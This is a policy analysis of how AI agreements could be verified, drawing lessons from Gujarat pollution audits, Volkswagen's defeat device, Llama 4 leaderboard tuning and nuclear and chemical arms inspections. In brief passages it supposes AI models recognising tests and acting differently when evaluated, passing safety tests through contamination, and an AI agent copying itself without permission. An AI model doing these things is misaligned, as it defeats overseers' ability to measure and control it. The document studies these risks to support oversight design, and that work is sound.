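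Bessent described the understanding in two ways that don't quite agree: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would violate the first but perhaps not the second, so a verifier couldn't say what counted as a violation.

Even a clearly written rule requiring human control over targeting would be among the hardest to verify. An officer who approves 200 targets in ten minutes is involved in each decision, but the software has in effect made it. Records of who approved each target and how long they took would help distinguish real control from a formality, but they would also show a rival how the army chooses its targets and how quickly it can strike.

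## Do reports and audits stay truthful when hiding pays?

Supporters of documentation expect penalties to keep most reports honest, and supporters of auditing expect an outsider to catch the dishonest ones. Skeptics expect both reports and audits to drift toward whatever suits the inspected party. These views are hard to test in AI, because outsiders rarely know whether a company's reports are true. Better evidence comes from other industries, where researchers have repeated measurements and compared their results with the official record.

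### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly audit since 1996. The plant hires and pays an auditor, who must visit three times, measure pollutants in the plant's air and wastewater, and report to the state regulator. On paper, an auditor could lose its certification for a false report, and the regulator could cut off a violating plant's water and electricity.

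Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested how truthful these audits were and whether different incentives would change them. They studied 473 plants, mostly textile factories, and randomly placed about half in a reformed system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
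- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900. Plants under the old system paid about $480 on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about $800, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements.
- Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within two weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between $700 and $1,050 per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the rechecks.

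The researchers also rechecked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of plants over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the rechecks found 59% over it. If emissions hadn't changed between visits, at least 52 of every 59 violators, or 88%, had received a clean report. That is close to the invented example, in which 95% of cheats filed clean reports.

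Auditors also reported readings between 75% and 100% of the particle limit for 73% of plants, but only 19% of the rechecks fell in that range. The auditors seem to have chosen numbers low enough to pass but not so low that they would attract attention.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than rechecks found it. The reform cut that gap to about 5 points. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants in the reformed system, so the improvement didn't come simply from attracting more honest firms.

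Some of the plants then became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The share of readings within the limit rose only from 57% to 60%, which could be chance. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases when a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% when it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

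Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began. The reform also didn't get more plants to submit audits. About three in ten in each group submitted none in a given year. Some had closed or said the rule didn't apply to them, but the researchers found signs that especially dirty plants were not submitting audits.

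### Why Volkswagen's cars passed

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests with genuine readings, unlike the false ones Gujarat's auditors reported. The certification test took place in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a set driving pattern. Volkswagen had installed software, known as a defeat device, that recognized the test and ran the pollution controls fully only during it. Technicians could therefore learn little about the car's emissions on the road, even if they measured the exhaust perfectly.

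In 2013, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research nonprofit, hired a West Virginia University team to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on the road. The ICCT wanted to find out for European governments whether diesels could be clean in real driving. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) fitted the cars with portable equipment, drove them around California's main cities, and drove one nearly 4,000 kilometers, mostly on highways. According to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015), one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times.

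The third car, a BMW X5, had average emissions at or below the limit, according to CarAdvice's *How a university team revealed Volkswagen’s emissions testing defeat device in 2014*. This showed that a diesel could meet the standard in real driving. Two of the three cars were also tested in a laboratory at California's air regulator, so the team could compare the same car in both settings.

Even with this evidence, exposing the cause took nearly 16 months. The team submitted its report in May 2014, and Volkswagen's engineers admitted using a defeat device in September 2015, according to a timeline by the university's emissions research center (CAFEE, 2019). The federal regulator tested only a few dozen vehicles a year, and its routine checks had not revealed a problem. In 1998, members of the same university had already helped expose similar devices in truck engines by Caterpillar and Cummins.

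AI models increasingly recognize tests too, so a model could behave like these cars even if no engineer intended it. An auditor can look for this by comparing the model's test results with its behavior in ordinary use, provided the auditor picks which records to examine.

### Local Law 144 and the meaning of silence

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion decisions to commission a yearly independent audit for racial and gender bias, publish it, and notify applicants. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers for evidence of compliance, and the students found 18 audits and 13 notices.

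The study can't show how many of the silent employers, about 95% of the total, broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment, for example by counting for more than any other factor, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Two employers could use identical software and only one would be covered. A silent employer might use no such tool, or it might have commissioned an audit and hidden the result.

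Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an investigator finds no evidence of compliance but can't call it a violation, and they list seven possible explanations for such cases. If one in ten of the employers used a covered tool, the 18 audits would mean that 46% of those using one complied, but if eight in ten did, the rate would be 6%.

The published audits may not be representative either. Nearly all reported an impact ratio above 0.8. A tool that selects 50% of men and 40% of women has a ratio of 0.8, and a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases treats anything lower as suspect. The tools may mostly be fair, or employers with bad results may have kept them private. The fine for not complying could reach $547,500 a year, but a published audit showing bias could lead to a far more expensive lawsuit. Consumer Reports' *New Research* cites the researchers'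 suggestion that lawyers may therefore advise clients to break the law and stay silent.

Official checks did little to resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that the comptroller's team found 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city had found one. The city had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose that they used AI, according to a statement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The law created no central collection of audits. Gutierrez and Metaxa (2025) found only 116 published by November 2024 and had great difficulty locating them and extracting their contents.

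### What AI companies disclose

Similar gaps make it hard to judge whether AI developers keep their promises. In 2023, leading companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models and protecting their weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that 16 companies had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting model weights.

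A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a commitment, which doesn't prove the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason to keep its security measures quiet. Some high scores also mean little, since companies whose models produce no images or audio got full marks for labeling such content. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which included no way to monitor whether companies kept them.

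*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their data, computing, testing and users. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers changed the indicators and the mix of companies between the two years, so the fall doesn't reliably measure how much disclosure changed. But some companies did withdraw information. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing it used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not.

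The index measures how much companies disclose, not whether their disclosures are true. Still, no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. This gap matters directly for the rule against using untested models, because a model that has already seen the questions in a safety test might pass by repeating suitable answers, and a reader of the test report would have no way to know.

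### The Llama 4 that people ranked and the one they got

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version", not the one Meta had released. According to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database, Meta disclosed this in fine print, saying that it had optimized the ranked version for conversation.

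LMArena responded that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customized (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the released version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The gaps between neighboring scores were often small, so the fall in rank may overstate the difference in quality.

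Meta may not have written anything false. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the leaderboard's rules didn't expressly forbid customized versions and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". But Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". In remarks quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

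*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the LMArena leaderboard let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. To see how much luck could contribute, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

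The margin of error on those scores was about 20 points either way. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would score, on average, about 20 points above the model's true level. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with Meta, but others can easily repeat the experiment with identical copies. The researchers recommend that LMArena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions.

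People discovered the mismatch within days because anyone could download and test the released model. Outsiders couldn't run that check on a model a company used only internally.

### Lies, omissions, selective tests and mistakes

These cases involve different kinds of misleading report, which call for different checks.

| | What the reader gets | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
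| Lie | A statement its author knows is false | Invented pollution readings | An independent measurement of the same thing |
| Omission | Nothing, or an incomplete account | Plants that filed no audit | A list of who must report, compiled by someone else |
| Selective testing | A true result that misrepresents the product | The ranked version of Llama 4 | A register of every test, and checks on the version in use |
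| Honest error | A wrong figure its author believes | A model's score inflated by chance | Repeating the measurement |

Volkswagen combined a misleading test with a lie, because it designed its cars to behave differently in the laboratory and hid the software responsible.

A single wrong figure is rarely enough to tell whether its author was dishonest or mistaken, but a series of them can be. Honest errors should fall on both sides of the truth. If an auditor's errors are independent and equally likely to help or hurt the client, the chance that ten in a row help is about one in a thousand. The bunching of readings just under Gujarat's limit was such strong evidence for this reason. An AI regulator could look for the same pattern in safety scores just below a pass mark, if it had enough scores from comparable tests.

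### What kept reports honest

Gujarat is the best evidence here on whether liability alone keeps reports honest, and it suggests that penalties do little when nobody checks. The regulator could already punish auditors for false reports, but it assumed the reports were unreliable and so reviewed them mostly as a formality, which gave auditors little reason to expect to be caught. AI regimes mostly lack the features that seem to have made a difference in these cases.

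| Feature | Where it helped | AI arrangements in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else assigns the examiner | Gujarat | Anthropic and OpenAI choose their assessors, and companies under the White House accord hire their own auditors |
| The inspected party doesn't control the pay | Gujarat | No common pool, though METR and Transluce have worked without fees |
| A second party rechecks the findings | Gujarat and New York | No routine rechecks, though the EU's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models itself |
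| Someone measures the product in real use | Volkswagen and Llama 4 | Partly, through assessors' access to internal systems |

If assessors were assigned at random, even unpaid ones would not have to please a company to be invited back. Rechecks are probably the easiest feature to add, because a second evaluator could examine a random fifth of the findings without new technology.

Rechecking filed reports doesn't reveal who should have filed one but didn't. To find them, a regulator needs its own list of developers and models, based on something like chip sales or data center records. The computing thresholds in SB 53 and the EU's rules are a clearer test than whether software "substantially" assists a decision, but they still rely on the developer's own figure for how much computing it used.

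### Bad auditing or badly designed audits

Defenders of auditing reply that these cases show the failure of badly designed audits, not of auditing itself. The Gujarat evidence supports them strongly, since the same audit firms reported more truthfully when their incentives changed. The reform was also affordable. Duflo and colleagues estimate that it cost about $1,300 per plant and tentatively put the benefits at $7,300. The Volkswagen case supports the defenders too, because outsiders found what the official test had missed.

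But an AI audit is harder to recheck than a pollution reading. A college can measure the same chimney ten days later with the same kind of instrument and compare both readings with the legal limit. Two competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model is dangerous because they asked different questions, and the company may have changed the model between audits. Rechecks would therefore work best on narrow claims, such as whether a particular version was given a specific test before anyone used it.

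Random assignment also needs a pool of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but only a few organizations can evaluate advanced AI, and they need weeks to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business. An AI evaluator might stay with one developer for two or three years and then have to move to another.

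The defenders' argument is weakest when applied to rival states. In Gujarat, a regulator with authority over both sides could assign the auditor, set the fee and order the rechecks. The United States and China have no such regulator. They could agree to draw inspectors at random from a list both had approved, but either could later refuse to admit them.

### A trial that would settle the question for AI

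Evidence from AI so far shows incomplete disclosure and selective testing, but it doesn't show how often an auditor gives a clean report to a developer that has broken a rule. A randomized trial could measure that. Developers would volunteer test systems, and a neutral group would plant violations in some of them, so the organizers would know in advance which systems broke the rules. The group might delete a required test result, replace an approved model with a retrained one, or run an unlisted model overnight.

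In one half of the trial, the developer would choose and pay the auditor and could hire it again. In the other, the organizers would assign auditors at random and pay them from a common pool, and a second team would recheck a fifth of their findings. Developers in both halves would earn a bonus for a clean report, giving them a reason to hide violations. Some systems would contain no violations, to measure how often auditors raise false alarms.

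If auditors chosen by developers missed 30% of the planted violations and assigned auditors missed 10%, the trial would need about 60 planted violations in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. It would need more if the same few auditors handled many cases. If each audit took as much work as METR's recent study of Anthropic, 120 cases would take one person about 60 years. If each audit instead checked only one narrow claim and took a week, the 120 cases would take one person about two and a half years, plus the time to audit systems without violations.

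If assigned auditors caught far more violations, the defenders would be right that design is the main problem. If both groups missed the same well-hidden violations, better incentives wouldn't be enough, and auditors would need evidence from the computers themselves. A trial with volunteers would still underestimate what a company might do to protect a product worth billions.

A smaller study could begin with the first audits under the White House accord. A second team, with the same access as the original auditors, could recheck a random fifth of the findings and publish how often the two teams disagreed and in whose favor.

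## Have inspection regimes caught determined cheats?

Arms control has the longest record of governments checking rivals that had strong reasons to lie. Inspectors have done well at sites that states declared but poorly at finding sites that states hid. Supporters of inspection cite the missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, which both sides mostly kept. Skeptics cite Iraq, which worked on a nuclear bomb while international inspectors visited its main research center twice a year.

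| Case | What the state declared | What it hid | What exposed it | How late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF and START treaties | Missiles and their locations | A banned Russian missile, according to the US | American intelligence | Unclear |
| Iraq before 1991 | Part of one research center | Uranium enrichment and bomb design | A lost war, then intelligence and inspectors | Years |
| South Africa | Nuclear material and sites | Seven nuclear devices, already dismantled | Its own president | 20 months after it joined the treaty |
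| Soviet Union | No biological weapons program | A large one | A defector | 14 years after the ban took effect |
| Syria | 26 chemical weapons sites | Munitions at other sites | A new government | More than 12 years |
| Iraq in 2003 | No nuclear program | No nuclear program | The accusation was false | |

### Missiles that both sides could count

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and the START treaties then cut the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how the checks worked. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations and kept it up to date. Inspectors had a yearly quota of 10 to 28 visits to listed sites, where they mostly counted missiles and measured their length.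 They didn't search for secret sites, and both sides relied on satellites and spies for that.

Baker found only one accusation of serious secret cheating under the three treaties with the most extensive checks. In 2014, 26 years after the INF Treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of developing and flight-testing a banned missile. Russia denied it, and the United States later left the treaty. On-site inspections had ended in 2001, so American intelligence had to detect the missile without them. It helped that a country can't develop a reliable missile without launching it, and others can watch a launch, whereas training an AI model involves no such visible event.

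According to Baker, the strongest verification system for each type of nuclear treaty has caught every known attempt at a serious violation, but there have been at most a few attempts. If there were three, a system that catches only 37% of violations would still have a 5% chance of catching them all, so this record is weak evidence that the systems are reliable. There may have been so few attempts because the checks deterred cheating, or because neither side wanted to cheat.

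### The undeclared part of Tuwaitha

Iraq had belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) since 1969 and had to declare its nuclear material to the IAEA. According to Thorne (1992), *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, inspectors before the 1991 Gulf War saw two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a storage facility at the Tuwaitha research center. These took up little more than a quarter of the site. Iraq did some of its secret weapons work in neighboring buildings.

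After losing the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had to accept inspections of any suspected nuclear site. It first declared that it had no material usable in nuclear weapons. The first team found buildings that had been stripped and, in places, wrecked further after the bombing. At a second site, Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the team noticed a far larger electricity supply than such a factory would have needed. Just after the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs that turned out to be magnets for enriching uranium.

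In 1991, inspectors in Iraq went to a military camp that held magnets for enriching uranium. Guards kept them out for three days, and by then the magnets were gone. The inspectors arrived at the next camp without warning. Two of them climbed a water tower, saw a convoy leaving through a rear exit, and sent colleagues to chase it. The inspectors photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with equipment. On July 7, Iraq admitted to three enrichment programs and to nearly 400 tonnes of uranium it had never reported.

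The inspectors used the photographs to decide where to go, and they brought back evidence that other governments could examine. Neither the photographs nor the inspections would have achieved this alone, and both depended on powers that Iraq had granted only because it had lost a war. Even then, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Iraq kept understating what its nuclear program had achieved.

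### What the Additional Protocol changed

As in Iraq, the original system missed secret nuclear facilities that Iran, Libya and Syria built while under ordinary IAEA safeguards (the agency's checks). Baker explains that the negotiators had expected intelligence agencies to report such sites and had considered far-reaching inspections politically unacceptable.

In 1993, the IAEA began working on ways to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct, and in 1997 it adopted a model Additional Protocol. States that accept the protocol must report more, including uranium mines and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice and take environmental samples elsewhere to detect tiny traces of uranium. A state may still say it can't provide access to a location, but it must then try to satisfy the inspectors some other way.

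By 2024, 137 states had given the IAEA extra powers by bringing the protocol into force. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency concluded that all nuclear material in 75 of them was in peaceful use. For another 61, nearly half of the total, it could say this only about the material they had declared, so it did not vouch for the absence of secret work there.

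The protocol has had one serious test, in Iran. Inspectors took samples at three suspected sites and found man-made uranium particles that the government struggled to explain, but the inspectors couldn't establish exactly what had happened there. Baker knows of no other state that pursued nuclear weapons while under the protocol.

Detecting a cheat doesn't guarantee that anyone can stop it. The first inspectors North Korea admitted under its safeguards agreement found that it had processed more plutonium than it claimed. Years of diplomacy failed, and North Korea left the NPT and built a bomb. Still, no state has acquired nuclear weapons while a member of the treaty.

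### South Africa's missing paperwork

South Africa is a test case for whether a willing state can prove that it has disarmed. It secretly built seven nuclear devices and then dismantled them. Stumpf, of the country's Atomic Energy Corporation, says South Africa finished dismantling them before it joined the NPT on July 10, 1991. The IAEA's members asked the agency to verify that South Africa's list of nuclear sites and material was complete, and the agency reported back in September 1992. President F. W. de Klerk did not reveal the weapons program until March 1993.

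Kelley (2023), an inspector who took part in the work that followed, describes it in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*. Accounting for the uranium was complicated, but the agency was able to do it. Confirming what had happened to the weapons was harder, because South Africa had destroyed most of the parts and records along with them. A few specialists managed it with the government's full cooperation. Kelley's first lesson is that nobody should destroy evidence before inspectors can analyze it.

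AI makes this problem worse. South Africa could at least show inspectors the uranium from its weapons, but a developer that deletes an untested model has nothing to show. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that it may be impossible to prove to another state that no copies remain.

### A ban without inspections and one with too few

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without any formal verification. The Soviet Union had helped create the treaty, yet ran a large weapons program in secret. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign governments had no right to inspect the laboratory. In 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the program, defected to Britain and described the secret work. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

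One informed defector thus revealed more than outsiders had learned in over a decade of suspicion. This supports the case for whistleblower programs, but the defector came forward 14 years after the ban took effect. Inspections might not have done much better, because a laboratory can grow dangerous germs in small quantities with ordinary equipment.

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for routine and challenge inspections, but Baker and colleagues note that no challenge inspection has taken place. When Syria joined in 2013, it declared 26 sites. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, was never able to confirm that declaration. Bashar al-Assad's government used sarin against civilians in 2017, and a chlorine attack hit the town of Douma in 2018.

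Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government invited inspectors in. In May 2026, the inspectors reported dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at sites Syria had never listed, according to the Associated Press (2026). Flatoff (2026) writes in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* that some of the rockets were the type used in a 2013 sarin attack that killed an estimated 1,400 people. More than 100 other sites may have been involved in Syria's chemical weapons program, according to a United Nations account of the OPCW's work.

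The inspectors doubted Syria's declaration and refused for a decade to certify it. They lacked access, and governments that shared their doubts never used the treaty's strongest tool to get it.

### The accusation that was wrong

By December 1998, the IAEA had found no sign that Iraq could still produce useful amounts of nuclear weapons material, and no key nuclear disarmament issue remained open, according to a text reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. Inspectors then stayed out of the country for almost four years. In 2002, the American and British governments accused Iraq of reviving its nuclear program, among other violations.

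Inspectors returned that November. Kelley recounts that Iraq cooperated extensively in 2003 to try to prevent an invasion, and that the IAEA thoroughly documented the absence of any nuclear program. A coalition led by the United States invaded anyway. Later that year, an Iraqi official working under the occupation also said there had been no such program. An IAEA official told Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, that this statement was consistent with the agency's findings.

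The accusers had some grounds for suspicion, because Iraq had lied in 1991 and obstructed inspectors for years afterward. But once a government treats both obstruction and cooperation as signs of guilt, no evidence can clear the accused. An AI agreement should therefore state in advance what would clear a party under suspicion. Otherwise, that party may expect punishment whatever it does and have less reason to comply.

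### Cheating that nobody found

The historical record of cheating leaves out the cheats who were never caught, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from it. If ten states had run secret programs and outsiders had learned of four, the record would contain only those four.

Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programs remain unknown. A state that builds a bomb often wants others to know, for deterrence or prestige, and new leaders often reveal what their predecessors hid. The first reason is weaker for AI, because a state could use a secret model to speed up its research or break into computers, and would lose much of the benefit by announcing it.

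### How much material matters, and how soon

Nuclear inspectors look for diversions large enough to make a bomb and don't try to account for every gram. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material with which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during production. The agency also estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb, assuming it has already built and tested everything else.

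| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

A significant quantity of natural uranium is 10 tonnes, so Iraq's unreported 400 tonnes amounted to about 40 significant quantities. Iraq would still have had to enrich it.

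Timely detection means discovering a diversion before the state can finish making bomb parts. Inspectors therefore visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, and aim for a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive kinds. Critics cited by Baker think a bomb could need only between a half and an eighth of the material the official figures suggest. Monthly visits also look too infrequent, because a state that took metal the day after one visit could finish the parts about three weeks before the next.

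### A significant quantity of computing

An AI agreement would need its own versions of both figures, one for how much hidden computing matters and one for how quickly a verifier must find it. No official figures exist. The first would have to combine chips and time, because a small cluster running for a year can do as much work as a large one running for a month.

Suppose, for illustration, that the parties agree that a model trained with 10²⁶ operations could be dangerous, and that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the significant quantity is

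10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

A cheat could reach it with 100,000 chips in 29 days, 32,000 chips in 90 days, or 8,000 chips in a year. The IAEA similarly distinguishes abrupt diversion, in one go, from protracted diversion, in many small amounts. A smaller cluster is harder to notice, but the verifier has more time to find it.

Breaking the rule against using untested models takes only a few chips, since that is enough to run a finished model. Like plutonium metal, which can quickly be made into a weapon, a finished model can be put to use almost immediately. To enforce the rule against a determined state, the verifier would have to learn of the model while it was still in training, so states would have to declare large training runs too.

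### Why the quantity shrinks every year

The computing needed to train a model of a given capability falls every year as developers find better methods and data, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as it is today. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess, from February 2026, that the same capability takes about ten times less training compute each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. Other estimates vary just as widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found 2 to 6 times, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests the figure may be 60 times.

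The following table applies Epoch AI's range to the invented threshold and gives the number of chips a cheat would need for a 90-day run.

| | 2 times a year | 10 times a year | 50 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | 32,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| After one year | 16,000 | 3,200 | 640 |
| After two years | 8,000 | 320 | 13 |
| After three years | 4,000 | 32 | 1 |

If the verifier can account for all but 5,000 of a country's chips, a dangerous training run could be done on the unaccounted-for chips after about ten months at the middle rate, or about two years and eight months at the slowest. The verifier could lower the threshold every year to keep up, but would then have to monitor ever smaller data centers and many more companies. Barnett expects this kind of regime to become unworkable if a single consumer chip is ever enough for such a run.

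The danger may be smaller than the middle column implies. Epoch AI notes that some efficiency gains appear only in very large training runs, so a cheat with a few hundred chips might not benefit from all of them. Much of the progress also comes from research, which an agreement could restrict. But that restriction would need verifying too, and a few people working on an idea are harder to find than a data center.

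Efficiency gains matter most for dangers tied to a fixed level of ability, such as helping someone make a weapon. If the fear is that a rival will get ahead, the danger depends on how quickly a cheat could overtake the other side.

### How long a government has to respond

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates a counterpart to timely detection for a pause between two rival countries. In the example, the trailing country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, so the leader has 12 months to discover a secret program and respond. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a program that starts later would catch up faster. If it started 24 months into the pause, the leader would have only 5.74 months.

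A shorter window requires more monitoring to deter cheating, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to one of the countries. In the example, this happens after 18.9 months, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes a pause not worthwhile at all. For comparison, Gan cites a proposal for a five-year pause by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

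All of these numbers depend on assumptions, including that computing power doubles every six months. A limit on new chips would slow that growth. Gan also counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the risk of exposing secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle.

### Baker's comparison, three years later

Baker's study was an early attempt to apply the nuclear record to AI in detail. Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, verifying rules on large training runs would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors had already managed. The direct cost of inspections could be similar to or lower than what states accept for nuclear safeguards, on which the IAEA spent about $150 million in 2022. To prepare, Baker recommended developing secure, affordable chip checks that protect secrets, and starting with a modest system that states could expand quickly, since the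 strongest nuclear systems had all grown out of weaker ones.

Work on the checks has progressed. The 2023 study relied on mechanisms built into chips. Later proposals by Baker and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart depend less on them, and engineers are now testing recomputation on real servers. States have made much less progress on a first system, since the American and Chinese governments have agreed to talks but not to any checks.

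Other changes have made the comparison less favorable. The study covered training, but models can now become more capable by working longer on each problem, so a verifier may also have to monitor how developers run them. Baker recognized that better algorithms would require lower thresholds, but a threshold that falls tenfold in a year would leave little time to build a verification system gradually. Nuclear safeguards took decades to improve, and the largest improvement came only after Iraq had nearly succeeded.

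### From a question to a judgment

Most findings will be less clear than a convoy carrying magnets for enriching uranium. When the IAEA's measurements don't add up, it first asks the state to explain. It can then repeat the measurements or request a special inspection, which gives it more access than a routine one. If it still can't resolve a serious problem, it reports the state to the UN Security Council. It can do this without proving that the state diverted material, as long as it can't verify that none was diverted.

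The IAEA uses its special inspection powers cautiously. Kelley counts only two special inspections in about 50 years, involving Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993, and argues that the agency has in effect given up the right by not using it. The agency prefers informal "transparency visits", which let both sides settle a question without a public confrontation. These visits are useful when a state wants to clear up a mistake, but a state that wants to hide something can decline them.

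An AI agreement could make each step automatic, so that nobody has to take the political decision to escalate. Suppose that a recomputation under the test rule fails to reproduce a reply. The parties might follow these steps, with deadlines chosen for illustration:

1. **Preserve.** On the same day, the host locks the stored records and leaves the server untouched.
2. **Ask.** The host has three days to explain the mismatch and identify any faulty part.
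3. **Repeat.** Within a week, both sides' equipment rechecks the reply and a larger random sample from the same server.
4. **Inspect.** Within two more weeks, inspectors examine that server and others that they choose on arrival.
5. **Judge.** Within another month, a panel appointed in advance finds a malfunction, a violation or an unresolved case.

The process can take up to about eight weeks, long enough for a 90-day training run to get roughly 60% complete. The host should therefore have to stop using the affected computers until the panel decides, which also removes much of the benefit of faking a malfunction. In return, the accuser may not impose penalties before the judgment, which makes it harder to use a broken sensor as a pretext.

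The parties can also agree on how many malfunctions are normal. If tests show that 1% of monitoring devices fail each month, about ten should fail each month at a site with 1,000. Thirty failures in one month would almost never happen by chance if the failures were independent. A bad batch of parts could still cause them, so inspectors would check whether the failed devices came from the same supplier or surrounded the same group of servers.

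An unresolved case needs consequences, such as more frequent checks at that site. Otherwise, a cheat would always try to keep the case unresolved. Choosing the panel is harder because the United States and China can each veto action by the Security Council. An agreement between them would therefore need panel members from other countries, or a rule that lets the injured party suspend its own obligations after the panel rules against the other.

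### Deciding who is responsible

Proof that a data center ran an untested model doesn't show who ordered the run. The government might have ordered it, or a company might have hidden the model from its own government. A thief might have stolen the model, or a foreign customer might have rented the chips. An AI agent might even have started a copy without permission.

Nuclear safeguards hold each state responsible for all the nuclear material under its control, which largely avoids the question of whether its government approved a violation. An AI agreement could do the same for large data centers and make the consequences depend on how the government responds to a violation. A government that shuts down the model, hands over the records and prosecutes the company has given good evidence that it didn't approve. But it could also sacrifice a company to protect its own secret program, so inspectors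 would still need to trace who paid for the chips and who received the results.

An accusation that begins with a foreign agency's tip also needs evidence that inspectors gathered themselves, like the samples from Iran. With AI, inspectors could use a tip to choose which committed records to recompute, but this would work only if the suspect computers were already being monitored. At a secret data center, the inspectors would have to arrive before the operator could erase the machines.

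## What each kind of evidence shows about the same rule

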